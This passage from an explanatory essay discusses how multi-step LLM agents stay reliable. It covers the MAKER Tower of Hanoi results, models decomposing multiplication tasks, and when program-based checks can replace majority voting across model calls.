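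The researchers supplied both the division into steps and the rule for each move, so the experiment shows that the models could reliably carry out a known plan. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company behind MAKER, says the same and leaves planning for later work. In a small follow-up, models divided multiplication problems themselves and voted on how to do it. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Since there are well-known ways to divide multiplication problems, this is only limited evidence that models can find good ways to divide unfamiliar tasks.

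Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to pass from one call to the next, because the position and the previous move are all the next call needs. In the shop job, a good next step may depend on why an earlier fix failed, and a short handover can leave that reason out.

### Which steps are cheap to check

A check that doesn't rely on another model's judgment can replace most of the voting. Suppose a program catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and has the model retry each step it rejects. With a 1% error rate per step, the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 690, with about 1% more calls. The program would have to catch about 97% of errors to match the majority vote of three.

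Code can check results that have to meet an exact condition. It can verify that a puzzle move is legal, recompute a sum, compare the number of records filed with the number received, or run a software test. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so passing one is weaker evidence of correctness than confirming that a move is legal.

It's much harder to check whether a diagnosis is right, whether a database design will suit next year's needs, or whether a search has missed an important document. An independent check may take as long as the original work. Voting is a poor substitute here, because the same clue can mislead every model, and two good plans may be worded so differently that software can't count them as the same vote.

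Many jobs contain both kinds of step. The shop agent has no quick way to confirm its diagnosis before it edits the code, but it can recalculate every old invoice afterward and compare the totals with the originals. If the software runs that comparison automatically, it will catch a changed total even when a summary has left out the owner's instruction.
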